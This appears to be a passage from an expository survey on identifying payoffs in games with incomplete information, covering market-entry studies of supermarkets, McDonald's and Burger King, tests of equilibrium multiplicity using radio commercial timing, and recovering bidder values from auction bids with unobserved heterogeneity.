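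Magnolfi and Roncoroni suggest that rival supermarkets matter more than malls, which would make sense if people use the two for different kinds of shopping. The intervals give some support to this, but they overlap, so they do not establish it on their own.

The private-information estimates imply that a French chain makes its rivals considerably more profitable, which is hard to believe. The model behind these estimates also assumes that the groups' shocks are independent. If all the groups like the same towns for reasons missing from the data, the model can explain why they enter together only if each group's presence raises the others' profits.

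In theory, the identified set under complete information should lie inside the set under weaker assumptions, but the estimated sets do not follow this pattern. For example, the estimated reduction in rivals' profits caused by a French chain can be as small as 0.39 under complete information, but is at least 1.55 under the weaker assumptions. Magnolfi and Roncoroni point out that this could be due to sampling error or to the complete information assumption being false. If the assumption is false, its estimates need not lie inside the wider set.

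### Removing the malls

Eight small markets in the data had a mall but no supermarket. Magnolfi and Roncoroni ask what would happen there without the mall. Since many equilibria are possible, they compare the highest probability an outcome can have in any equilibrium before and after the mall is removed, averaged over the eight markets.

| Change in the highest possible probability of | Weak assumptions, information may change | Weak assumptions, information stays the same | Complete information |
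|---|---|---|---|
| No supermarket group | −0.24 to 0.27 | −0.22 to 0.29 | −0.56 to 0.04 |
| At least two groups | −0.42 to 0.24 | −0.41 to 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.40 |

A regulator who assumed complete information would expect more competing supermarkets to enter if malls were removed. Under the weaker assumptions, removing malls could raise or lower the probability of having at least two supermarket groups. It could lower the probability because the estimates are consistent with malls increasing supermarkets' profits.

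It helps to hold the firms' information fixed when predicting the expected number of supermarket groups, using the method that Bergemann, Brooks and Morris developed for such predictions. With information fixed, removing the mall lowers both ends of the predicted range in most of the eight markets. Magnolfi and Roncoroni see this as a sign that malls may benefit the industry. But the ranges with and without the mall overlap, so the number of groups could still rise. They conclude more cautiously that there is no clear case for restricting malls, which seems right given how little can be learned from the data about the malls' effect.

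Much of this uncertainty would remain even if the observer knew the payoffs. When Magnolfi and Roncoroni fix the payoffs at their best-fitting values, the ranges for the probability of no entrants and of at least two entrants shrink by only about 30% on average. Fixing the information as well narrows the ranges by about another 20%. The 2023 published version of their paper also reports that both estimates and predictions differ from those under stronger assumptions.

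### When firms can see what their rivals did

In the example where Δ = 3, some pairs of firms enter together and both lose money. This is a reasonable prediction for the day the stores open, but less so for data collected years later, since at least one of the firms should have left by then.

Koh proposes Bayes stable equilibrium for markets where firms have seen what their rivals did and can still change their own decisions. The mediator now publicly announces every player's recommended action. In equilibrium, each player is willing to follow their own recommendation after seeing the others' and learning what they can from them. Koh cites the founder of Tully's Coffee, who described opening across the street from every Starbucks because Starbucks was good at finding locations. A firm that learns from its rival in this way may enter a market that looked unattractive in its own research.

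The change to the constraints is small. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, a firm that enters must expect to gain on average over the markets where its rival enters and those where it does not. Koh requires the firm to be content in each case separately:

Σ ψ(1, 0, ε₁, ε₂)(β + ε₁) ≥ 0 and Σ ψ(1, 1, ε₁, ε₂)(β + ε₁ − Δ) ≥ 0

The conditions for staying out split in the same way. Adding the separate conditions gives the original ones, so every Bayes stable equilibrium is also a Bayes correlated equilibrium. The identified set therefore either shrinks or stays the same.

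In the example with high and low shocks, the set of possible values for Δ shrinks from the range 1 to 3.5 to the single value 1. A firm with a high shock that has entered alongside its rival must be earning at least zero, so Δ is at most 1. A firm with a high shock that stays out when its rival has entered must have nothing to gain by entering, so Δ is at least 1.

This is also the answer under complete information, and Koh shows that the two answers match in general. When firms know their own shocks and can see their rivals' actions, the rivals' shocks no longer matter to them. The possible outcomes are then the same as if every firm knew everything and none randomised, so the complete-information model describes the outcomes even if firms do not know one another's profits.

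The two models differ if firms may not know their own shocks. The separate conditions then need to hold only on average, with the average also taken over a firm's own possible shocks. In the example, any Δ between 0 and 1 would fit the data, so the observer could no longer be sure that the firms compete. But Δ could not exceed 1, because no firm would stay in a shared market where it was certain to lose money.

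### McDonald's and Burger King

Koh applies the method to about 55,000 urban census tracts in the United States in 2010. McDonald's alone was in 15% of them, Burger King alone in 6%, both in 5% and neither in 74%. The variables that affect only one chain's profit are the distance to its headquarters and whether it has outlets in neighbouring tracts.

The chains rarely left a tract. Between 1997 and 2019, a tract with a McDonald's had a 95% chance of still having one three years later, and a tract with a Burger King had a 92% chance. This is consistent with stable outcomes, but also with high costs of closing a restaurant. A chain that has paid for a building may keep the restaurant open even if it would not build there again. Koh assumes that the costs of changing a decision are small compared with long-run profits.

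No parameter values fit the data if both chains know their own shocks, so Koh tries two weaker assumptions. The first is that the chains may know nothing about their shocks, and the second is that McDonald's knows its own shock but Burger King may know nothing. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the effects on profit, in standard deviations of the shock, and for the correlation between the chains' shocks.

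| | Neither need know its own shock | McDonald's knows its own shock |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of Burger King on McDonald's | −1.83 to 1.62 | −0.89 to −0.14 |
| Effect of McDonald's on Burger King | −1.81 to 1.22 | −1.19 to −0.25 |
| Effect of poor local access to healthy food | −0.71 to 1.31 | 0.25 to 0.54 |
| Correlation between shocks | 0.00 to 0.99 | 0.42 to 0.91 |

Without any assumption about what the chains know, the observer cannot tell whether they compete. If the observer assumes that McDonald's knows its own shock, the estimates show that each chain clearly hurts the other and that both do better where healthy food is hard to find.

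Koh defends this assumption with press reports that other restaurants used to open next to McDonald's to take advantage of its market research. These reports make it plausible that McDonald's knows more than Burger King, but not that McDonald's knows its own profits exactly. The narrow intervals also call for caution, because an identified set shrinks both as an assumption becomes more informative and as it comes closer to being incompatible with the data. Here, adding the assumption that Burger King knows its own shock makes the set empty.

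The rejection of that stronger assumption depends on outcomes being stable. Bayes correlated equilibrium allows more outcomes, so the same data could be compatible with two chains that know their own shocks and sometimes regret where they opened. Koh also acknowledges that the payoff functions or the assumed distribution of the shocks could be wrong, which could explain the rejection.

Koh reports that public actions reduce the volume of the identified set to at most 5% of its volume under Bayes correlated equilibrium. Volume is the product of the lengths of the intervals for all twelve parameters. It would fall to 5% if each interval became 22% shorter, so the interval for any one parameter may shrink much less than the volume does.

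### Who shares information with whom

An observer may not know what the players have learned but may know who talks to whom. In a company, for example, a supervisor may see everything that a subordinate sees. In *Games with information constraints*, Galperti and Perego (2025) study games in which only some players receive signals at first, and the signals then spread along a known network. If a path leads from one player to another, the second learns the first one's signal.

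Any Bayes correlated equilibrium is possible when every player can receive signals directly and no players are linked. If all players are linked to each other, all information is public. Other networks fall between these two cases.

The standard approach needs some changes when one player can see another's recommendation. If firm 2 sees firm 1's recommendation, firm 2 must be willing to follow its own recommendation when it knows both. The mediator may also have to recommend probabilities instead of definite actions. In matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match, a player who could see a definite recommendation to the opponent would exploit it. With these changes, Galperti and Perego can still describe all the possible outcomes with linear inequalities.

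A single link can be very informative for the observer. In the entry example with high and low shocks, suppose firm 2 sees everything firm 1 sees, including firm 1's shock. If firm 1 does not randomise, firm 2 can work out what firm 1 will do. Firm 2 would then enter alongside firm 1 only if Δ is at most 1, and stay out with a high shock only if Δ is at least 1. The range of 1 to 3.5 again shrinks to the single value 1, although firm 1 may know nothing about firm 2.

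Adding links does not always reduce the possible outcomes. If some players can get information only from others, an additional link may let a message reach them more privately. Two sources could each carry half of a coded message without learning its content, because each half is meaningless alone, like the red and blue labels in the betting example.

Galperti and Perego use their theoretical results to study how a manager should organise teams, not to estimate payoffs. An econometrician who wanted to estimate payoffs with them would need to know the network. This may be realistic for offices of one company, but competitors seldom reveal whom they talk to.

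### Firms that pay to learn their own profits

Koh's results suggest that some firms may not know their own profits when they decide whether to enter. In Jeong's model, each firm knows the recorded covariates but not its shock, and decides how precise a signal to buy.

The model draws on the theory of rational inattention. In the standard version, a firm with an average entry probability of p that would earn v by entering a particular market does so with probability

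p·exp(v/λ) / (p·exp(v/λ) + 1 − p)

where λ is the price of a unit of information. Suppose a market is equally likely to bring a profit of 1 or a loss of 1. If λ is 1, the firm enters 73% of good markets and 27% of bad ones. If λ falls to 0.5, it buys better information and enters 88% of good markets and 12% of bad ones.

This gives the observer a definite prediction for any payoffs and information costs, whereas Magnolfi and Roncoroni's approach gives a range. Jeong shows that the payoffs and information costs are point identified if some variable affects only one firm's profit. Applied to US airlines, the model implies that low-cost carriers buy less precise information about their profits than other airlines and spend less on it. Jeong considers this consistent with the carriers' focus on low costs and simple operations.

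The finding is plausible, but other explanations could produce similar data. An airline that knows little about its shocks reacts mainly to public facts such as the size of the cities, so an observer can predict its entry fairly well from covariates. An airline whose shocks vary little would also be predictable, even if it knew them perfectly. To distinguish these cases, the observer must know or assume something about how much each airline's shocks vary.

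Jeong also assumes that the airlines' shocks are independent given the covariates. Navarro and Takahashi's tests on earlier airline data suggest that such shocks are not independent. If airlines share knowledge about demand that is missing from the data, some of what the model attributes to the cost of information may instead be due to that shared knowledge.

### Are the methods practical?

The computation is manageable for a few firms. In their two-firm simulation, Magnolfi and Roncoroni checked each candidate in less than 30 seconds. They tried 25,000 candidates for each identified set, which would take up to nine days on a single processor, but the checks are independent and can be split across many processors.

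The number of firms is a more serious limit. With ten possible values for each shock, a game with three firms has 8,000 unknowns, and one with six has 64 million. This is one reason Magnolfi and Roncoroni combined the Italian supermarket chains into three groups. But their grouping treats Auchan and Carrefour as a single player and ignores any competition between them.

Koh reduces the number of candidates to check. Checking one candidate also shows which direction would improve the fit, so a computer can move quickly to a good candidate and then explore the area around it. To allow for sampling error, Koh replaces each exact frequency with a range, which keeps every check a linear program. But the exploration could miss a separate part of the identified set, and it does not reduce the size of games with many firms.

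Observers can use faster methods if they are willing to assume complete information, which Magnolfi and Roncoroni wanted to avoid. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (Koh, 2022) rewrites a standard set of inequalities for these games using logit probabilities. The parameters that satisfy them form a convex set, which an observer can find without simulation or grid search.

The more fundamental objection is that the ranges are wide, which faster computers will not change. More varied covariates can narrow the ranges for payoffs, as they did in the simulations. They help less with predictions, because firms with the same payoffs can behave differently if their information differs. An observer who wants narrower predictions therefore also needs evidence about what the firms know. In Koh's study, assuming that McDonald's knows its own shock reduced the width of the range for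 Burger King's effect on McDonald's from 3.45 to 0.75, so records of McDonald's market research might help an observer more than data on many more census tracts.

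## What does correlation between players' actions reveal?

An observer without records of what firms knew can look for indirect evidence in how their decisions vary together. If firms' private shocks are independent and there is a single equilibrium, their decisions are independent given the recorded covariates, so the probability that both enter is the product of their entry rates. Navarro and Takahashi's first test relied on this independence, and Tang (2009), in *Estimating Simultaneous Games with Incomplete Information under Median Restrictions*, also describes the prediction as testable.

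Aguirregabiria and Mira expect most datasets to fail the test. A correlation that remains can come from three sources:

- Both firms see something that affects their profits but is missing from the data, such as strong local demand.
- Both see something unrelated to profits, and it determines which of several equilibria they play.
- Their private signals are correlated. For instance, each firm may get its own confidential quote from a builder, and the quotes may tend to be high or low together.

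### Three explanations for the same data

Suppose each of two firms enters with probability 0.8 in half of all markets and 0.2 in the other half, and their decisions are independent within each half. The observer does not know which markets belong to which half. Each firm enters 50% of markets overall, so if their decisions were independent across all markets, both would enter 25% of them. Instead, both enter 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 34%. Exactly one firm enters 32%, and neither enters the remaining 34%.

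Suppose firm i earns β + εᵢ if it enters alone and β + εᵢ + G if the other firm enters too. G is positive for complements, such as two shops that attract customers to each other, and negative for competitors. Each shock εᵢ is standard normal, so a firm that expects to earn v before adding its shock enters with probability Φ(v).

First, suppose that the shocks are private and independent, with β = −1.40 and G = 2.81. The entry probability p must satisfy p = Φ(β + Gp), which has three solutions: 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The data could come from a single game in which half the markets are in the equilibrium with p = 0.2 and half are in the one with p = 0.8.

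Second, suppose that G = 0, so the firms ignore each other, but β is 0.84 in half the markets and −0.84 in the rest. Both firms know which kind of market they are in. Since Φ(0.84) is 0.8 and Φ(−0.84) is 0.2, the data are the same.

Third, suppose G and β are both 0 in every market, and the firms' private shocks have a correlation of 0.54. Each firm enters when its shock is positive, which happens half the time, and both enter in 34% of markets.

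The three explanations lead to different predictions about policy:

| Source of the correlation | G | Firm 1's entry rate if firm 2 is barred | Each firm's entry rate with a subsidy of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equilibria | 2.81 | 8% | 96% |
| Hidden demand | 0 | 50% | 64% |
| Correlated private shocks | 0 | 50% | 69% |

The subsidy has such a large effect in the first row because it eliminates the low equilibrium. Firms in every market then expect each other to enter.

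The observer cannot even tell whether the firms help or hurt each other. Suppose they compete, with G = −0.5, and β is 1.24 in markets with strong demand and −0.74 in the others. Each firm again enters with probability 0.8 in the strong markets and 0.2 in the others, so the two tend to enter the same markets despite competing, because both respond to demand that the observer cannot see.

### Inferring the sign of the interaction

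An observer who can rule out hidden demand and correlated private shocks learns a good deal from the correlation between players' actions. *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information* (de Paula and Tang, 2012) proposes a test for the sign of the interaction effect G that needs no assumption about the form of the payoffs, the distribution of the shocks or how players choose among equilibria. The test does require the players' private signals to be independent given what the observer sees.

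Within any one equilibrium, the firms' decisions are independent, so any correlation in the data must come from pooling markets that are in different equilibria. In each equilibrium, firm 1's entry probability is p₁ = F(β + Gp₂), where F is an increasing function that depends on the distribution of the shocks. If G is positive, p₁ is higher in equilibria where p₂ is higher, so the two decisions are positively correlated across markets. If G is negative, p₁ is lower where p₂ is higher, so the correlation is negative. If G is 0, firm 1 has only one possible entry probability, so there is no correlation.

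An observer who applied this to the example would subtract 25% from 34%, get a positive difference, and conclude that the firms are complements playing at least two equilibria. Now suppose the firms are competitors, with β = 1.40 and G = −2.81. In one equilibrium, firm 1 enters with probability 0.8 and firm 2 with 0.2, and in another the probabilities are reversed. If each equilibrium is played in half the markets, both firms enter together in only 16% of markets.

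With more than two players, the test compares each player's action with the number of others who take the same action. If a player behaves the same way in every equilibrium, the test cannot determine how the others affect that player. In an earlier version of the article, De Paula and Tang (2011) give an example with three players who each prefer the others to stay out. Player 2 enters with probability 0.78 and player 3 with probability 0.01 in one equilibrium, and these probabilities are reversed in the other. Player 1 enters with probability 0.06 in both.

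If all markets are in one equilibrium, the observer can still learn how competition affects one firm by using a variable that directly affects only the other. In the earlier example, a cost that only firm 1 pays lowers its entry rate from 40% to 24% and raises firm 2's from 40% to 44%. Pooling equal numbers of markets with and without the cost produces a negative correlation, which correctly indicates that competition hurts firm 2. But the correlation is only −0.007, and an observer would need about 80,000 markets for an even chance of detecting it. Comparing firm 2's entry rates directly would require far fewer markets.

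The result depends heavily on independence. If the 34% came from hidden demand, the test would indicate complements even for firms that ignore each other and for the competitors with G = −0.5.

De Paula and Tang relax the assumption for data in which each market appears more than once and stays in the same equilibrium. They pair firm 1's decision in one period with firm 2's decision in another. If private shocks are independent over time, a firm's shock in one period is unrelated to its rival's shock in another, even if their shocks within a period are correlated. In the example, correlated private shocks would produce joint entry in 25% of these pairs, whereas two lasting equilibria would still produce 34%. To infer the sign of G as well, they also assume that a firm that is more willing to enter in one equilibrium than in another is more willing at every value of its private shock.

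The pairing does not remove hidden, lasting differences in demand between towns. A town that is good for business this year was probably good last year too, so these differences would also produce the 34% figure.

### When do radio stations play their commercials?

Radio stations are a promising case for the theory because they could coordinate on one time for commercials just as well as on another. Advertisers want all stations to play commercials at once, so that listeners cannot avoid them by changing station. The stations' own interests are less clear. A station keeps more of its audience during a break if its rivals are also playing commercials, but if all stations do, listeners may turn to a CD or switch off.

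Sweeting (2009), in *The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials*, estimates a game of incomplete information to find out which consideration matters more. The data come from detailed logs of what US music stations broadcast on 59 days in 2001, roughly the first five days of each month. Private information is plausible here because presenters fit commercials around songs and news in real time, and rivals do not know exactly when a song will end.

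Sweeting assumes that the stations in a city play the same equilibrium every day, but that different cities may play different equilibria. For example, stations in one city might tend to take their commercial break at ten minutes to the hour, and those in another at five minutes to. The baseline model also assumes that each station cares equally about all its rivals and that they all follow the same strategy. Sweeting finds that stations want to play commercials at the same time, especially in rush hour and in smaller markets, although their coordination is "far from perfect".

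De Paula and Tang repeated the exercise without the assumptions about symmetry or the form of the payoffs. They took the three largest stations in each market, whose combined market share averaged 41%, and recorded whether each was playing commercials at five minutes to the hour. They had about 6,500 observations for each of four hours of the day.

| Hour | One equilibrium rejected? | Sign of the interaction |
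|---|---|---|
| Noon to 1pm | No | Not determined |
| 4pm to 5pm | Yes | Positive |
| 5pm to 6pm | Yes | Positive |
| 9pm to 10pm | No | Not determined |

This fits Sweeting's explanation. Drivers are less likely to switch off the radio, so a station gains more in rush hour by matching its rivals' commercial breaks, and this stronger incentive makes multiple equilibria more likely. De Paula and Tang divided the markets into three groups by size and found clear evidence of coordination only in the group of smallest markets, and only during the two rush hours.

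They also paired the largest station's choice on one day with the second station's choice from the day before and the third station's from two days before. The evidence for several equilibria in rush hour remained, so the correlation is unlikely to have come from events that affected all the stations on a single day, such as breaking news.

A lasting local feature that affects payoffs could still explain the correlation. For instance, if all stations in a city carried traffic bulletins at the same fixed time, they might find the same minutes convenient for commercials without caring what their rivals did. The lack of correlation at noon and in the evening is evidence against features that operate all day, but not against traffic bulletins, which matter mostly in rush hour. Sweeting's interpretation seems more natural for a choice between two nearly equivalent times than for entry, where towns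 differ in many ways that affect profits.

### Telling hidden demand from several equilibria

Aguirregabiria and Mira allow for both kinds of hidden public signal at once. Each market has a type that the players know but the observer does not. Types may differ in payoffs, in the equilibrium the players choose, or in both. They assume that private shocks are independent and have a known distribution.

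The first step is to recover the types from the frequencies of different combinations of actions. Two firms are not enough for this, because their decisions provide only three independent frequencies, while two types have five unknowns: each firm's entry rate for each type, and the share of markets that belong to the first type. The data in the example would look the same if both firms entered with probability 0.9 in 36% of markets and 0.275 in the rest. The observer can tell only that there are at least two types.

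A third firm that behaves like the other two would resolve the ambiguity. All three would enter 26% of markets if the entry probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, but 27.6% under the alternative. Except in special cases, an observer can recover two types from three players who each choose between two actions, and four types from five such players. Grieco's rural markets have too few players for this, since they never had more than two grocery stores. However, Aguirregabiria and Mira find some two-player games in which the observer can recover the types and payoffs by estimating them together.

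The number of types can vary with the covariates. In a classroom example, pupils' effort depends on the teacher's effort, measured from 0 to 1, and on what pupils expect of one another. There is one equilibrium if the teacher's effort is below 0.48 or above 0.61, and there are three between these values. At 0.52, the probability that a pupil works hard is about 5%, about 50% or more than 90%, depending on the equilibrium.

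The second step is to work out the payoffs for each type, using a variable that affects some firms but not others. Suppose there are three firms and G is multiplied by the fraction of rivals that enter, so the equilibria in the example are unchanged. Firm 1's entry rate p₁ reveals its expected profit, because

Φ⁻¹(p₁) = β + G × (average entry rate of its rivals)

If a cost that falls only on the other two firms takes two levels, we get two equations for each type, which are enough to find β and G.

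Suppose the cost reduces the rivals' entry rate from 80% to 70% in the busier type of market. If the types are two equilibria of one game, firm 1's entry rate falls from 80% to 71%. Its expected profit falls from 0.84 to 0.56, so G is 0.28/0.1, or about 2.8, and β is about −1.4. The quieter type gives the same values, so the types differ only in what the firms expect of one another. If instead the types differ in demand and the firms ignore each other, firm 1 still enters 80% of the time. The observer then finds that G is 0 in both types and β is 0.84 in the busier type and −0.84 in the quieter one.

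Grieco could not show that these explanations can be told apart using the data. Aguirregabiria and Mira show that this is possible without assuming a particular form for payoffs or the distribution of types, but their method needs at least three players and a suitable cost variable.

### Matching the types

The observer has to recover the types separately for each value of the covariates, and the data do not label the types. The observer therefore also has to match types across covariate values, a problem that Aguirregabiria and Mira found earlier work had neglected.

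The table shows what the observer would find if the types differed only in demand and the firms ignored each other.

| Rivals' extra cost | One type: firm 1, rivals | Other type: firm 1, rivals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
| Moderate | 80%, 70% | 20%, 12% |
| High | 80%, 60% | 20%, 8% |

With the correct matching, firm 1 never reacts to its rivals. But suppose the observer had only the first two rows and matched the busy type in the first with the quiet type in the second. Firm 1's entry would seem to fall from 80% to 20% as its rivals' fell from 80% to 12%, which implies that G is about 2.5. Matching the remaining two types would imply that G is about 3.4. The observer would wrongly conclude that the firms are strong complements, when in fact they ignore each other.

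Matching busy types with busy types, as in this table, assumes that no covariate reverses the effect of the hidden factor. The matching would fail if, for example, tourists were good for business in towns with a beach and bad for it elsewhere.

Aguirregabiria and Mira show that the problem is solvable if the hidden factor adds a fixed amount to profit. G must then be the same for both types, which rules out the wrong matching because 2.5 and 3.4 differ. More covariate values also help. With all three rows, the equation for firm 1's expected profit holds for the correct matching but cannot hold exactly for any other.

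Checking every matching soon becomes impossible, since two types and 50 combinations of covariates already give more than 500 trillion matchings. *Estimation and inference in games of incomplete information with unobserved heterogeneity* (Fan, Jiang and Shi, 2024) avoids this by building up the matching in steps. One wrong match makes the whole matching wrong, so the procedure can discard a matching as soon as a few covariate values fit badly. It takes less than a second with thousands of trillions of matchings, whereas an earlier method took thousands of seconds with only millions.

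Fan and colleagues then group types with similar estimated payoffs, with a penalty for each extra group to avoid finding too many. They treat types in the same group as different equilibria of one game, and types in different groups as games with different payoffs. With enough data, the method finds the right number of groups. In a small sample, it could mistake two games with slightly different payoffs for two equilibria of the same game.

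### Correlated private shocks

None of this helps if the correlation comes from private shocks. Suppose, under the third explanation, that there are three firms and each pair of shocks has a correlation of 0.54. All three firms enter in 26% of markets, and every combination of actions is as frequent as it would be if firms entered independently, with probability 0.8 in half the markets and 0.2 in the other half. An observer who followed Aguirregabiria and Mira's first step would conclude that there are two types of market when there is only one.

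Correlated private shocks also change how a firm reasons about competition. A firm that gets a low quote from a builder should expect its rival to have received one too, which makes the rival more likely to enter. The added risk of competition makes the low quote less valuable than it seems.

In the two-firm example, the correlation between decisions would reveal the correlation between shocks but nothing about the interaction. Suppose β = −G/2. A firm with a shock of 0 thinks its rival is equally likely to enter or stay out, so it expects to earn nothing from entering. For any G between −1 and 1, there is therefore an equilibrium in which each firm enters when its shock is positive, and the data are the same whether the firms are competitors, complements or neither.

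Aguirregabiria and Mira mention two papers that allow for such shocks, by Wan and Xu and by Liu, Vuong and Xu. Both assume that the observer sees all the players' public information and that the data come from a single equilibrium. Wan and Xu also consider only equilibria in which each player acts when their private signal passes a cutoff. These models therefore attribute any remaining correlation to private signals, just as de Paula and Tang's basic test attributes it to several equilibria.

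A cost that only one firm pays remains informative under all three explanations, provided it is unrelated to hidden demand and to the other firm's shock. Such a cost is therefore better evidence of whether the firms interact than the correlation between their actions.

### Public signals within large groups

In a market with 100 firms, the observer could see directly whether firms were entering at a rate of 80% or 20%, without having to infer the types from combinations of actions. The observer would still not know whether demand or expectations caused the difference.

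*Econometric Inference on Large Bayesian Games with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Song, 2018) divides players into information groups, such as the pupils of different schools. Everyone in a group sees the same public signal, and their private information is independent given the public signals. Schools may differ in size, payoffs and the equilibrium their pupils play. Pupils may also disagree about how likely events are, so Song does not need a common prior. The main restriction on beliefs is that anything a pupil considers almost certain must in fact be very likely.

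Song's method relies on pupils in a large group having little reason to regret their choices. Suppose each of 100 pupils smokes with probability 0.8 and cares about the proportion of others who smoke. That proportion has a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points, so a pupil who knew the probability would learn little more by seeing what everyone did. Song calculates an upper limit on regret that holds whatever the pupils believed. The observer can then rule out payoffs under which too many pupils would have wanted to change their decision after seeing what the others did.

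In Song's simulations, the method almost always detected a positive peer effect when there was one, while ignoring the possibility of regret gave invalid results. The method needs many players but not many separate games, so it could work with a single large school. It would be of little use for studying two firms deciding whether to enter a town, because each firm's profit depends heavily on the other's decision, which it cannot predict.

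## What do bids reveal about values in an auction?

An observer can learn more from a bid than from a yes-or-no entry decision, because a bid is an amount of money. The observer also has less to estimate, because the auction's rules determine how each bidder's profit depends on the other bids. If bidders know only their own values, a single formula can convert each bid into the bidder's value. The formula can give badly wrong values when bidders share information that the observer lacks.

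### From a bid to a value

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, bidders submit their bids in secret, and the highest bidder gets the object and pays that bid. Suppose a bidder with a private value of v bids b. Let G(b) be the probability that every rival bids less than b, and g(b) the density of the highest rival bid at b. The expected profit is

(v − b)·G(b)

A slightly higher bid wins more often, which is worth (v − b)·g(b) per unit of increase, but it also costs more whenever the bidder would have won anyway, which happens with probability G(b). At the best bid the two effects balance, so (v − b)·g(b) = G(b), and therefore

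v = b + G(b)/g(b)

In a 2000 article, Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong pointed out that an observer can estimate everything on the right-hand side from the bids, without solving for the equilibrium or assuming any particular distribution of values.

Suppose two bidders have independent values, each uniform between 0 and 100. In equilibrium each bids half their value, so a rival's bid is uniform between 0 and 50. Then G(b) = b/50 and g(b) = 1/50, and the formula gives v = 2b, so a bid of 30 comes from a value of 60.

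We can also use the formula to check the model. The recovered value must rise with the bid, so if it falls anywhere, the bids could not have come from an equilibrium of this kind.

### A feature that only the bidders see

In the formula, G must describe what the bidder believed about rivals, but the observer estimates G from past auctions. That estimate can differ from the bidder's beliefs if bidders know something about the object that is missing from the data.

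Suppose half the paintings in a series of auctions are damaged. Bidders see the damage at the viewing, but the observer's records don't mention it. Each of two bidders values a damaged painting at between 0 and 100 and an undamaged one at between 0 and 200, with all values in each range equally likely. Bidders still bid half their value, so bids go up to 50 for damaged paintings and up to 100 for undamaged ones.

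A bidder who bids 75 knows that the painting is undamaged and that the rival's bid is uniform between 0 and 100. So G is 0.75, g is 0.01, and the formula gives the correct value of 150. An observer who pools all the auctions finds that 87.5% of bids are below 75 and that the density at 75 is 0.005, because half the auctions have no bids that high. The formula then gives 75 + 0.875/0.005, or 250.

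This observer thinks the bidder could have bid less with little risk of losing, and that only someone with a very high value would have chosen not to. The observer overstates the value behind every bid above 50 by 100, but happens to recover the correct values from the lower bids. The average recovered value is 100 instead of 75, and the average gap between value and bid is 62.5 instead of 37.5.

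The observer could notice that the two bids for a painting tend to be high or low together, which independent private values cannot explain. In 2002, Li, Perrigne and Vuong extended the formula to correlated private values by estimating G and g separately for each level of the bidder's own bid. This works perfectly for the paintings, but only because the distributions are convenient. Suppose instead that an undamaged painting is worth 25 more to everyone than a damaged one. A bid of 40 could come from a value of 80 for a damaged painting or 55 for an undamaged one, and the extended formula would assign a value of 67.5 in both cases.

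### Separating shared costs from private ones

Krasnokutskaya (2004), in *Identification and Estimation in Highway Procurement Auctions Under Unobserved Auction Heterogeneity*, studies auctions in which firms bid for a contract and the lowest bid wins. Krasnokutskaya assumes that a firm's cost is y·x, where all bidders know y and only the firm knows x. The firms' values of x are independent of one another and of y. Krasnokutskaya uses the correlation between bids to recover y.

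If y doubles, all costs double, and so do all equilibrium bids. Each bid is therefore y·a, where a is what the firm would have bid if y had been 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log b₁ = log y + log a₁ and log b₂ = log y + log a₂

The two log bids in an auction have only log y in common, so their covariance equals the variance of log y. In the first painting example, log bids have a variance of 1.12 and a covariance of 0.12, so the shared part has a variance of 0.12 and the private part a variance of 1. Averages of higher powers reveal further features of the two distributions, such as their skewness. Krasnokutskaya relies on a 1966 theorem by Kotlarski, which recovers both distributions in full. The last step is to apply the inversion to the distribution of a, as if y had been 1 in every auction.

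The observer learns the two distributions but cannot split an individual bid into its parts. A low bid might come from an easy project or an efficient firm.

Independence is a strong assumption, but the observer can test it. With four bidders, the ratio of the first two bids should be unrelated to the ratio of the other two, because y cancels out of both. Krasnokutskaya conjectures that bids alone could not identify the model if the private parts were also correlated. The same difficulty arises with entry decisions when hidden demand and correlated private shocks may both be present.

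The method also needs two bids chosen at random from each auction, but some records contain only the winning bid or the highest few. *Order Statistics Approaches to Unobserved Heterogeneity in Auctions* (2022) extends the analysis to these records.

Krasnokutskaya applied the method to highway maintenance contracts in Michigan between 1997 and 2003. Firms received a detailed description of each project and visited the site, so they probably knew a good deal that was not in the data. The estimated average mark-up over cost depends heavily on how the model treats this knowledge:

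| Assumption | Average mark-up |
|---|---|
| Independent private costs, no hidden shared part | 15% |
| Correlated private costs, no hidden shared part | 11% |
| Independent private costs and a hidden shared part | 7% |

An observer who ignored the shared part would have overestimated the mark-up by $33,000 or $61,000 on average, depending on the model, and might have concluded that the state needed to attract more competition. The published version of the study, *Identification and Estimation of Auction Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Krasnokutskaya, 2011), attributes only 34% of the variation in firms' costs to private information.

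### Private or common values?

Private costs are a reasonable assumption for simple maintenance work, because a firm would learn little about its own costs from a rival's estimate. An oil lease is different, because the amount of oil in the ground is the same for everyone and each firm has only an estimate of it. In 1996, Laffont and Vuong showed that bids alone may not distinguish the two cases.

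With common values, a bidder still balances winning more often against paying more, but the object's expected value given a near tie replaces the private value v. This is because a slightly higher bid changes the outcome only when the strongest rival has bid almost the same amount. The inversion recovers this expected value, and a bidder with a private value equal to it would have made the same bid.

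In *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris give an example that fits this result. Two bidders have independent signals between 0 and 1, and the probability that a signal is below s is √s. In one version, each bidder's signal is their own private value. In the other, the object's value to both bidders is the higher of the two signals. In both versions, a bidder with signal s bids b = s/3, and the inversion gives 3b, which equals s. In the common-value version, s is the object's value if both signals equal s.

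The seller's revenue averages 1/6 in both versions, but it can differ between them if the rules change. Suppose the seller offers the object at a fixed price of 1/3 and picks a buyer at random from those willing to pay. With common values, even a bidder with a signal of 0 expects the object to be worth the other bidder's signal, which averages 1/3. Both bidders are therefore always willing to buy, and revenue doubles to 1/3. With private values, nobody buys if both signals are below 1/3, which happens a third of the time, so revenue averages 2/9. An observer with unlimited data on bids from the original auction could not predict which of these revenues the seller would get.

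One way to distinguish common values from private values is to compare auctions with different numbers of bidders. With common values, winning suggests that the rivals' estimates were lower, and the more rivals there were, the more the winner has probably overestimated the value. The resulting risk of overpaying is known as the winner's curse.

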